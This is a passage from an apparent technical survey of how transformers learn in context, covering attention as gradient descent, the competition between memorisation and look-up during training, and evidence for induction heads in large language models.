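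$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O W_V = \frac{\eta}{N}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & -I\end{pmatrix}$$

The query and key matrices keep only the inputs, and the value matrix keeps only the outputs. Because of the minus sign, the query's output slot holds the negative of the prediction, and the readout flips the sign back. The network's weights stay fixed while $\hat{w}$, a rule that exists only implicitly in the activations, changes.

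For example, let the hidden rule be $w = (2, 1)$, and let the context contain two examples:

- input $(1, 0)$ with output 2
- input $(1, 1)$ with output 3

The query is $(1, 2)$, so the right answer is 4. With $\eta = 1$, the gradient step gives $\hat{w} = \frac{1}{2}\big(2\,(1,0) + 3\,(1,1)\big) = (2.5,\ 1.5)$, and the prediction is $2.5 + 3 = 5.5$. The attention head produces the same prediction without computing $\hat{w}$. Its scores are 1 and 3, so its output is $(2 \times 1 + 3 \times 3)/2 = 5.5$.

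A second layer can improve the prediction. Because of the minus sign, the first layer also subtracts its prediction from the output at each example's position, leaving errors of −0.5 and −1. A second layer that applies the same weights to the examples adds $(-0.5 \times 1 - 1 \times 3)/2 = -1.75$ to the prediction, bringing it to 3.75. A softmax head with the same scores would copy the two outputs as a weighted average of about 2.88, and no weighted average of 2 and 3 can reach 4.

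### Does training find these weights?

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on contexts of ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. Its loss was the same as that of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones left the loss unchanged. When the inputs were larger than in training, both got worse in the same way. Together, these results are stronger evidence than a match in predictions, since two different algorithms can agree on ordinary inputs.

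*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies the same question mathematically. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the 2023 paper found that the best single layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a fixed matrix rescales the step differently in different directions. Each further layer can perform one more step.

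The match with gradient descent is looser in deeper models. Trained models with two or five linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a modified method that also transforms the inputs at each step, so that directions in which the inputs vary a lot do not dominate. For the five-layer model, they had to tune ten numbers, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights no longer worked with the simple correction for scale. They concluded that the deeper models use a related algorithm.

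Feed-forward blocks extend the method to nonlinear rules. A block can turn each input into new features, and the attention layer can then fit a linear rule to those features. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained transformer fitted sine waves from ten points in much the same way as a network whose last layer takes one gradient step.

### The link to the induction circuit

The hand-built layer needs each input and its output at the same position, but the item-label task and ordinary text separate them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a two-layer attention-only model on contexts in which inputs and outputs alternate. Although the model had two layers, it reached the loss of one gradient step rather than two. Just before its performance jumped, the first layer's output at each position began to depend on the neighbouring token. They concluded that the first layer combines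 each input with its output and the second takes the gradient step.

This resembles the induction circuit, but the layer copies in the opposite direction, from the output back to the input before it. It can do this only because it can attend to later positions. Training took about ten times as long as when the pairs were already combined, and it failed when layer 1 used linear attention. Softmax seems to matter for the copying step, which has to select a single position.

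von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of learning by gradient descent. The formula for one step shows when this is true. If the items are orthogonal vectors of length one, $x_i \cdot x_q$ is 1 for a matching item and 0 for all others. The output is then the matching item's label, times a constant, and with several matches it is the sum of their labels. On such data, one gradient step and a look-up are the same computation. They differ when the query resembles several examples without matching any of them.

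### Objections from language models

The construction proves that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that this gives little support to the claim that language models trained on ordinary text learn from prompts in the same way. They reason that the small models train on the same type of task that researchers test them on, while language models only learn to predict text.

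They also compare the hand-built matrices with those of LLaMA, a language model. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the hand-built query and key matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because many different weights perform the same computation. Rotating every vector in the residual stream, and adjusting the hand-built matrices to match, would fill those matrices with nonzero entries without changing any prediction. Another objection, that the factor $\eta/N$ would have to change with the number of examples, applies to linear attention but not to softmax attention. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a softmax head averages over any number of examples.

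The argument from order is better. A single gradient step on all the examples gives the same result in any order, but language models' answers depend on the order of the examples in the prompt. Shen and colleagues measured this difference in the seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA, using ten orderings of eight news classification examples. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but not all related methods, because a causal mask makes order matter in any model with several layers. In layer 2, the error at an early example can reflect only the examples before it.

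Shen and colleagues also found that prompting LLaMA and training it on the same examples changed its predictions differently. In that comparison, gradient descent updates all or part of the language model, whereas in the small models it updates an implicit linear rule. The result is therefore strongest as evidence against the idea that a prompt acts like extra training. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) describes the question of whether pretrained transformers use gradient descent as still under debate. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their own findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

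### Classification and softmax attention

Two other objections are that language models use softmax attention and that they choose between tokens instead of predicting numbers. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) addresses both with a classification task. Each context has its own randomly placed classes, and the model must classify a new point from labelled examples.

They start with linear attention. Before the gradient step, every class has the same predicted probability. The step therefore raises the logit of each example's own class and changes all the logits by a shared amount, which the final softmax ignores. With each example's class written as a one-hot vector $y_i$, the new logits are

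$$z = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

This is the formula from regression again, so one linear attention layer is enough. With softmax attention and inputs of length one, the logits become

$$z = c\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\frac{e^{\,\text{beta}\, x_i\cdot x_q}}{\sum_k e^{\,\text{beta}\, x_k\cdot x_q}}$$

Dragutinović and colleagues show that softmax attention also performs a gradient step, but with a similarity measure that falls off with distance instead of the dot product. The learning rate also depends on the context, and is smaller when many examples lie close to the query. Their trained models behaved much like the corresponding gradient steps. Softmax attention did better than linear attention in harder versions of the task, and both the similarity measure and the adaptive learning rate contributed.

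The reply shows that the mathematics still works with softmax and classification, but it also makes the gradient descent claim less distinctive. In the last formula, each example votes for its own label, and examples closer to the query get more weight. An induction head with approximate matching does the same thing. One gradient step from zero is always a weighted sum of the labels, so calling it gradient descent adds little. From the second step on, the model has to use the errors left by earlier steps, as in the numerical example above, which a single vote cannot do.

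Several softmax heads can also imitate linear attention. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues found that heads trained from random weights develop outputs that cancel when added together, and that the layer then approximates a version of gradient descent and does better than one head. To see why cancelling helps, suppose a head multiplies the scores $s_i$ by a small number $\epsilon$. Its attention weights are then about $\frac{1}{N}\big(1 + \epsilon(s_i - \bar{s})\big)$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. Subtracting a head that uses $-\epsilon$ removes the constant part and leaves $\frac{2\epsilon}{N}(s_i - \bar{s})$, which is linear in the scores.

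Linear attention may still be a poor guide to how models handle text, where nearby tokens are related. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied regression with inputs that are correlated along the sequence. If the query is independent of the context, $N$ correlated examples are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k+\rho}\,N$$

independent ones in their linear model. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in the outputs, and $k$ measures the correlation, with $k = 1$ for independent inputs. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $k = 2$, for example, 100 examples are worth 60.

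If the query is also correlated with the context, the most recent examples are especially informative. This correlation helped every architecture tested, but it helped softmax attention much more. Softmax attention can give extra weight to the examples most like the query, whereas linear attention compresses the whole context into the same summary for every query. The formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$ holds for weak correlations. The larger benefit for softmax is an experimental result that the theory does not explain.

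### When more layers help

If each layer performs one gradient step, deeper models should fit rules better. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports results for models that apply the same layer 5, 10 or 20 times to 60 examples with 20 features each. The deeper models learned faster and reached a lower loss. But training compared the model's estimate directly with the true hidden vector, which gives the model more guidance than next-token prediction does.

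Depth does not always help. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) cites earlier findings that several steps are useful if the inputs vary in different directions from one context to the next. If the directions stay the same, training can build the right rescaling into the weights, and one step is enough.

Raj and Reddy add a second condition, on the hidden rules. They compare models that can pass the same total amount of information between positions, such as one layer that pools eight numbers from the context and eight layers that pool one number each. The deep model's advantage is that its next measurement can depend on the first number. If the hidden vector $w$ follows a normal distribution, this doesn't help, because no result changes which measurement is most useful. In their experiments with such vectors, deep and shallow models did equally well, with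 or without feed-forward blocks.

Depth did help when the possible rules formed a tree. In the main experiment, the tree had eight levels and 256 end points, each representing a possible $w$. Each $w$ has one coordinate for each of the 255 branching points, but only the eight on the path to its end point are nonzero. Their signs show which way the path turns. A deep model can measure the first coordinate, follow its sign to the next branching point, and continue down the tree.

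A one-layer model has to set all its measurements in advance. It can find the turn at a given level by adding up all the coordinates there, since only one is nonzero, but this also adds up the noise in up to 128 coordinates. At the noise level Raj and Reddy used, their theory predicts that summing works for about three levels, while following the path works for about six.

The trained eight-layer model did better than the best one-layer strategy that could be computed, but worse than following the path perfectly. Replacing the model's keys with keys from a context with a different hidden vector tested whether it adapts its measurements. The error rose sharply if the two paths separated near the top of the tree and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed if the paths separated late or the replacement began in a late layer.

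In this model, the numbers gathered so far form a task vector, which the feed-forward blocks use to choose the next measurement. Gibson and colleagues' two-layer model, by contrast, completes its task vector in a single round of pooling. A two-layer model can make only one such choice, so small models can show that a later layer uses an earlier result, but they can't show a long search. The theory also doesn't cover softmax attention, although Raj and Reddy found that depth helped in conventional softmax models too.

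### What each mechanism needs

| Mechanism | What the data must offer | Architecture that is enough | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | Repeated tokens with informative successors | Two attention layers | Queries with no match in the context |
| Task recognition from pairs | Chains that recur in training | Two layers with feed-forward blocks | New chains, unless the task vector is long enough and training is varied |
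| One gradient step | Examples of a rule that also covers new inputs | One attention layer if inputs and outputs share a position, otherwise two | Rules that need several corrections |
| Several gradient steps | Rules that one step fits poorly | About one layer per step | Too few layers for the number of steps |
| Adaptive search | Rules arranged so that early results narrow the options | Several layers with feed-forward blocks | Rules for which all measurements can be chosen in advance |

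Each experimental design makes some of these mechanisms hard to see. For example, when the items are orthogonal, a gradient step looks like copying. To find out which mechanism a model uses, researchers therefore have to vary both the data and the architecture, or intervene inside the network as Gibson and colleagues did.

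## When does a small model learn from context and when does it memorise?

When the training data allow a model either to copy an answer from the context or to recall it from its weights, which it does depends on the statistics of the data and how long the model is trained.

### Training data that favour in-context learning

Chan and colleagues wanted to know why language models learn from context without being trained to. They suspected the cause was the statistics of text, in which words recur in bursts, most words are rare, and the same word can mean different things in different documents. They varied each of these properties separately in the training data of 12-layer transformers.

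In a bursty sequence, three of the eight image-label pairs came from the query's class. Another class also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the images were random, so with 1,600 classes, the context contained the query's class in only about one in 200 of them. A larger share of bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less memorisation.

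Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and raising it to 12,800 made the effect stronger. This is partly because each class appears less often when there are more classes. But with 1,600 classes, the model also memorised more slowly when it had seen each class the same number of times.

Giving each class several possible labels, but only one in any given sequence, also favoured in-context learning. More variation between the images of a class had the same effect, which surprised the researchers because it makes the task harder. The variation hampered memorisation more than it hampered look-up.

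In all these experiments, changes that increased one kind of learning reduced the other. This trade-off disappeared when the frequency of each class was proportional to one divided by its rank, as is roughly true of words in many languages. The models then memorised the most common classes and still learned new ones from context, but they never memorised the rare classes. With a much stronger skew, in-context learning declined.

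Reddy reproduced these effects in a much smaller network with two attention layers:

| Change to the training data | In-context learning | Memorisation | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies of the query's class in the context | Rises | Falls | The context gives more evidence |
| More classes | Rises | Falls | There is more to memorise |
| More variation within classes | Rises | Falls | Classes are harder to learn |
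| Frequency proportional to 1/rank | Strong | Strong for common classes | Rare classes still require look-up |
| Some sequences without the query's class | Loses out | Wins | Look-up fails on those sequences |

The last row differs somewhat from the earlier result, because the larger transformers did learn from context when 90% of their sequences were bursty. But some lost part of this ability later in training.

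Reddy also trained the network on sequences in which the query's class appeared only by chance. The network then memorised the labels perfectly, so a lack of capacity does not explain why it learned from context in the other runs. Reddy suggested that the two solutions develop independently and that their relative speeds determine how much each contributes.

### A race between two circuits

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy turned this suggestion into a theory. Their transformer has one attention layer and a feed-forward block. Each item shares a position with its label, so the model needs no previous-token head. With 100 pairs in the context, the model memorised when the training data had far fewer than about 10,000 distinct pairs and learned from context when the data had far more.

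To explain the threshold, they add two separate scores for the label. The feed-forward block sees only the queried item and can memorise its label, while the attention head can find the item in the context. The head has a matching strength, beta, and a readout strength, w. Early in training, these grow as

$$\frac{d\,\text{w}}{dt} \approx \frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^{\text{beta}} - c_2\,\text{w}\big), \qquad \frac{d\,\text{beta}}{dt} \approx \frac{c_1}{N}\,\text{w}\,e^{\text{beta}}$$

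Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the feed-forward block alone gives to the wrong label. It starts near 1/2 and falls as the block memorises. Because $c_1$ multiplies both rates, memorisation slows the growth of the look-up circuit. The unfinished circuit hardly affects the loss, so it does not slow memorisation. The two methods share no weights, but they still compete because whichever lowers the loss first takes away the other's training signal.

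Without memorisation, the circuit would need a time $t_{\text{ICL}}$ proportional to $N$ and independent of $K$, the number of distinct pairs. With memorisation, it forms only if

$$t_{\text{ICL}} < T_K, \qquad T_K = 2\int_0^\infty c_1(t)\,dt$$

$T_K$ measures how long the feed-forward block takes to memorise all the pairs. If the block lacks the capacity to do so, $c_1$ never reaches zero, $T_K$ is infinite and the circuit always forms. This is the capacity account, in which a model learns from context because it has run out of room to memorise. If $T_K$ is finite, the outcome depends on whether the circuit forms before the block memorises all the pairs.

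Nguyen and Reddy measured $T_K$, the time taken to memorise $K$ pairs, in separate feed-forward networks and found that the networks could memorise up to 50,000 pairs, five times the threshold. In this model, then, the threshold depends on whether the transformer memorises the pairs before it learns the look-up circuit. $T_K$ grew as $K^{0.7}$, which implies that the threshold should grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs in the context. The exponent measured in the full transformer was 1.41. Doubling $N$ raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7, because the transformer learns the look-up circuit more slowly when the context is longer.

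The race also explains why identical training data can lead to opposite results. Suppose $c_1$ halves at regular intervals, with $T_K = 1{,}000$. A circuit that would take 500 units of time by itself then takes 693, and one that would take 990 takes 4,605. A circuit that would take 1,001 never forms. Small differences in the starting weights can greatly change $t_{\text{ICL}}$, so near the threshold some runs learn from context fairly soon and others never do. About 250 runs near the threshold split in this way.

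Even the balance of labels matters. If the labels in a context are random, one usually occurs more often than the other, and the query is slightly more likely to have that label. This pushes w a little in the right direction. When every context had exactly 50 of each label, many more runs failed to learn from context, and the threshold rose greatly.

### What rare tokens and changing partners do to the gradient

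*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves a related result for the two-layer induction circuit. In its task, each common token has a usual partner that the model can memorise, while rare tokens are new every time. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, and $f_v$ the share of common queries whose partner in the context differs from the usual one. Once the model has memorised the usual partners, the gradient for the induction circuit is multiplied by

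$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

If 10% of queries are rare and 10% of the common ones have a different partner from the memorised one, this factor is 0.19. The remaining 81% of queries no longer train the induction circuit, because the model already answers them from memory. Repeating the relevant pair in the context can make up for the lost training signal.

In the theory, rare items, changing labels and bursts all affect the gradient. They also explain why a model can sometimes learn both memorisation and look-up. If the model can memorise the label for every query, the training signal for look-up can disappear. If it can never memorise the labels for some queries, the signal only weakens, and the look-up circuit forms late.

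The factor is exact only when the partners are fully memorised and the vocabulary is very large. In the paper's experiments, memorisation was nearly complete before the three strengths of the induction circuit had grown much, so the first condition roughly held.

### Two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues found a place for both the race and the capacity limit in the Markov-chain task. Their models all began by counting single symbols. What came next depended on $K$, the number of chains in the training data:

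| Number of chains | Next strategy | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises | Still memorises |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counts pairs, which works on new chains | Memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | Counts pairs | Expected to keep counting pairs |

The lower threshold comes from a race between the statistical induction head and the circuit that memorises. Across 64 runs with 94 chains, the induction head either formed early or did not form within 50,000 steps. Models somewhat above the threshold eventually memorised their chains, so they had enough capacity to memorise from the start.

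Gibson and colleagues explain the sharp split by treating the prediction as a weighted mixture of the two circuits' predictions. Training gives more weight to the circuit that currently predicts better, and a circuit with less weight receives a smaller gradient. An early lead therefore grows, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

They tested this account with two interventions:

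- They slowed the learning of previous-token attention in layer 1, which the induction head needs. The threshold roughly doubled.
- They told the second feed-forward block which chain each sequence came from, which made memorising faster. The threshold rose about tenfold.

The first test is cleaner because it changes only the speed of learning, not the architecture. The second also removes the need for the model to identify the chain, so it could relieve a capacity limit as well as speed up memorisation.

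The upper threshold is harder to measure, because the training loss keeps falling slowly and a model might still memorise if training went on. Gibson and colleagues therefore estimated it from smaller values of $K$. The time between the appearance of pair counting and the switch to memorising grew roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(7{,}000 - K)^2}$$

By this formula, the period lasts about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and becomes infinite at 7,000. A second estimate used the fraction of chains that a model memorises, which fell steadily beyond about 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000. Both estimates are extrapolations, but they agree fairly well.

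In the reduced model that can only build a task vector, this limit grew roughly exponentially with the vector's length, up to a length of about 100 numbers for ten symbols. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder, which turns the vector into a prediction, lowered the limit about tenfold. Adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. The model can apparently tell the chains apart well enough, but has trouble recalling the right table for each one.

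Neither 94 nor 7,000 is a general constant. Both depend on the model and the task, as the interventions and the reduced model show.

### Why in-context learning can fade

Between the two thresholds, a model loses its ability to handle new chains even as its training loss keeps improving. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the same decline in 12-layer models on the image task. Every training context contained the query's class, so the model could always answer by copying. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then slowly disappeared as memorisation increased. Chan and colleagues' earlier runs had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, while most of the new runs lasted 50 million.

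Wider models lost in-context learning more slowly, as did models trained on more classes or on moderately skewed class frequencies. Adding layers did not reliably help. More images per class raised the peak of in-context learning but made its decline steeper. With 256,000 images in total, 12,800 classes of 20 images preserved in-context learning better than 1,600 classes of 160. This fits the race account, since each class appears less often when there are more classes.

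Weight decay, which penalises large weights, could prevent the decline for as long as Singh and colleagues trained their models. It worked when they applied it to the feed-forward blocks or the image encoder, but not when they applied it only to attention. Too much weight decay brought the decline back.

The model of Nguyen and Reddy shows how weight decay on attention can even cause fading. Once the look-up circuit works, the loss is approximately

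$$\text{loss} \approx c_3\,e^{-\text{w}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\text{w}^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on w, and $c_3$ falls from about 1 towards 0 as the feed-forward block memorises. The best w satisfies $\text{w}\,e^{\text{w}} = c_3/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it is 5.2 before memorisation, 0.57 when $c_3$ has fallen to 0.001, and 0.09 when $c_3$ is 0.0001. The circuit becomes a cost with little benefit, and training removes it.

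This cannot be the whole explanation, because in-context learning fades in the simplified model only when there is a penalty on w, but it faded in the 12-layer transformers without weight decay.

### Rivals that share parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* traces the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only model, which received two image-label pairs and a query. The model ended up with a hybrid strategy that gives a memorised label only if the context contains it. To see which strategy the model was using during training, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. A model that copies from the context then gives the swapped label, while one using the hybrid gives the label from training. Copying dominated at first, the two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the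 hybrid dominated after that.

The change happened in layer 1. The researchers took snapshots from training and replaced layer 2 and the readout with their final versions. Every snapshot taken after the initial plateau behaved much as it had before the replacement. When they froze layer 1 at some point in training, the model's behaviour stopped changing.

In layer 1, the heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. In both strategies, layer 2 attends to the label that best matches the query. At first, the label's position holds a record of the item before it. Later, it probably holds a stored representation of the label's class, though the researchers could not check this directly.

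Since both strategies use the same layer 2, they can help each other as well as compete. When the researchers shuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the model got stuck on a long plateau. When they gave a new model the layer 2 from a model that had ended with the hybrid, the new model learned to copy quickly.

The layer 2 used in that test might have kept traces of the earlier copying phase, so the researchers repeated the test with a model trained only on sequences that the hybrid can solve and copying cannot. This model's layer 2 helped when taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences, but not earlier or later. Learning the slower hybrid strategy thus seems to produce a layer 2 that copying can also use for a while. Once the hybrid had fully formed, copying did not appear even when the training data allowed it.

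A small mathematical model reproduces this course of events. It has four vectors and the loss

$$\big(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\big)\,\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

The starred vectors are the targets, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vector $a$ stands for the layer-1 part of copying and $d$ for the layer-1 part of the hybrid, while both strategies use $b$ and $c$. In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and the others have 20, so $d$ takes longer to learn and copying develops first. Copying can never remove the small error $\mu$, so only the hybrid can bring the product to zero. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time, so $a$ shrinks again once $d$ has formed.

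If $\mu$ is zero, copying has no lasting disadvantage and should survive. In the image task, this error may arise because copying has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid can compare the query with a fixed representation of the class. When the researchers used exactly the same image in the context and the query, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. This is good evidence that copying usually fades because its matches are slightly imperfect.

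### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same changes without looking at circuits. They ask what an ideal learner would do if it preferred simple strategies but gradually accepted more complex ones that predict better. They treat the model's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising strategy and a generalising one. After $t$ training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

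$$\eta = g\,t^{\,1-a}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower memorising's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex memorising is. The paper estimates complexity by compressing the code and data each strategy needs and raising the compressed size to a power. The only fitted numbers are $a$, $g$ and this power.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. The loss term grows with $t$ and eventually favours memorising. More tasks make memorising more complex, so the switch comes later:

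$$t^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{g\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

For example, when $a = 1/2$, doubling $\Delta C$ quadruples the wait. The formula predicts that the time until the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and experiments confirmed this.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, classification and a task of estimating symbol frequencies. Its predictions closely matched those of the trained transformers, including in settings not used to fit it. For linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Models with wider feed-forward blocks memorised more, and their fitted penalty on complexity was weaker.

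The close fit shows that loss and complexity describe average behaviour well. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same data and training time, so it cannot explain why some runs with 94 chains form an induction head and others don't. Explaining that difference requires looking at the race and how sensitive it is to the starting weights.

### How much data memorising needs

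Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive a similar trade-off from the data instead of fitting it. Each document comes from one of $K$ topics, and each topic assigns fixed probabilities to $m$ symbols. The order of the symbols doesn't matter, so a one-layer transformer is enough. It can predict by counting the symbols in the document, or it can learn all the topics and recognise which one the document comes from.

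The $K$ topics have $K(m-1)$ free parameters. If an ideal learner has seen $P$ documents of $L$ symbols each, its loss exceeds that of a learner who already knows the topics by about

$$\frac{K(m-1)}{2PL}$$

With 512 topics and 32 symbols, there are 15,872 parameters, so 124 documents of 128 symbols each contain one symbol per parameter. With ten times as many documents, the excess loss is about 0.05. Twice as many topics require twice as much data.

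Counting is much simpler to learn because it needs a table of only $m^2$ numbers (1,024 in this example), however many topics there are. With many topics, a model therefore learns to count first and specialises later, which worsens its performance on new topics. Trained transformers matched both predictions, which used no fitted parameters. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) similarly reports that test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

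Cagnetta and Christensen add that a sufficiently expressive model must specialise eventually if it has unlimited data and training time. The upper threshold of Gibson and colleagues is consistent with this, because it comes from the limited expressiveness of a particular small transformer. But the threshold is hard to confirm, because a model that will never memorise looks the same for a long time as one that will memorise very late. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even models trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising.

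## Do large language models form the same circuit?

Large language models develop induction heads, usually early in training and around the time the models get sharply better at using context. It is harder to show that these heads work the way they do in a two-layer model. Muşat and colleagues reduced their whole model to a few tables, but nobody can yet do that for a model with dozens of layers and feed-forward blocks.

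The original evidence comes from Olsson and colleagues, who tracked 34 transformers as they trained on text. The small models had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward blocks. The six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights.

### Identifying a head by its behaviour

Olsson and colleagues needed a test that works on a model of any size, so they defined an induction head by its behavior on random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to.

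Suppose a sequence consists of $n$ random tokens followed by the same $n$ tokens again. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that each token in the second half gives to the token after its earlier copy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

A perfect induction head scores 1. With $n = 50$, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times and averaged the score over ten such sequences.

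In small attention-only models, the score agreed well with a measure, computed from the weights, of whether a head matches the current token against what previous-token heads have copied. The researchers could not reverse-engineer the heads in models with feed-forward blocks, so we can use a high score there to identify what a head does but not how it does it. In GPT-2, they saw evidence of the second algorithm that Elhage and colleagues had mentioned, which relies on position vectors instead of key composition. A head that uses this algorithm could get the same score with a different circuit.

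The textbook description is incomplete even for two-layer models when they are trained on ordinary text. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, whose replication appears alongside the paper, replaced the attention of trained heads with idealised rules and measured how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact single-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) likewise distinguishes induction heads that specialise in long matches from those that specialise in short ones.

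### One jump in models of every size

In every model with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly. Before the jump, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower than the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

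The jump in in-context learning came between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the full-scale models, and between 1 and 3 billion in the small ones. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. The one-layer models had no bump and no induction heads.

Individual predictions changed as expected if the models had started to copy. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", which had already occurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. General progress in modelling English would not explain the second change.

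The gap of 0.4 hardly depends on model size. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Olsson and colleagues point out that lowering an already low loss by another 0.4 is probably harder, so large models may use additional mechanisms that this measure does not capture.

### Causal evidence and its limits

Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning may appear together because they have a common cause. At the jump, a model might be learning to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful heads at once. Large models have more heads that could combine layers. The timing is also less precise for large models, because Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of the full-scale models only each time the number of training steps doubled, so roughly one snapshot fell during the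 jump.

The causal evidence comes from removing heads more than 50,000 times across snapshots of the small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the jump to the end of training. In models with feed-forward blocks, induction heads clearly mattered, but it was harder to tell how much because the blocks can combine the outputs of several heads.

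Their main method removed a head's output while keeping all attention patterns the same as in the intact model. It therefore measures what a head copies, but not how it affects where later heads attend. A previous-token head can look unimportant in this test even if the induction heads depend on it.

The table gives the authors' own ratings of how well each kind of evidence supports the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

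| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys shift the jump | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |

For the large models, Olsson and colleagues also argue from continuity. Their measurements look alike from the smallest model to the largest, so if the mechanism changes somewhere in between, none of the measurements detect it. They acknowledge that large models often behave quite differently from small ones and treat the continuity argument as an argument by analogy.

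*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in language models while they predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence that models larger than the two-layer ones rely on induction heads for sequences where copying helps, but the experiment did not measure how much they rely on them in ordinary text.

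Induction heads also sit relatively earlier in deeper models. They are in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but in the 24- and 40-layer models most of them are in the first half of the layers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise finds them mostly in the early-middle layers of the Pythia models, a family of open language models. Many later layers can therefore build on what the induction heads copy.

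### A law for the timing in natural text

If the same process produces the circuit in large and small models, its timing should follow a common rule. At first the reports seemed to disagree. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), by Aoyama and Wilcox, put the change between 64 million and 2 billion tokens, and found that the timing was affected by batch size, the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights.

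Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, turned this into a formula. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size and the context length. They then added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For each model, they plotted the best head's prefix-matching score over training, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the end of the flat first segment as the moment of emergence. For batch size $B$ and context length $C$, the number of updates until then is

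$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

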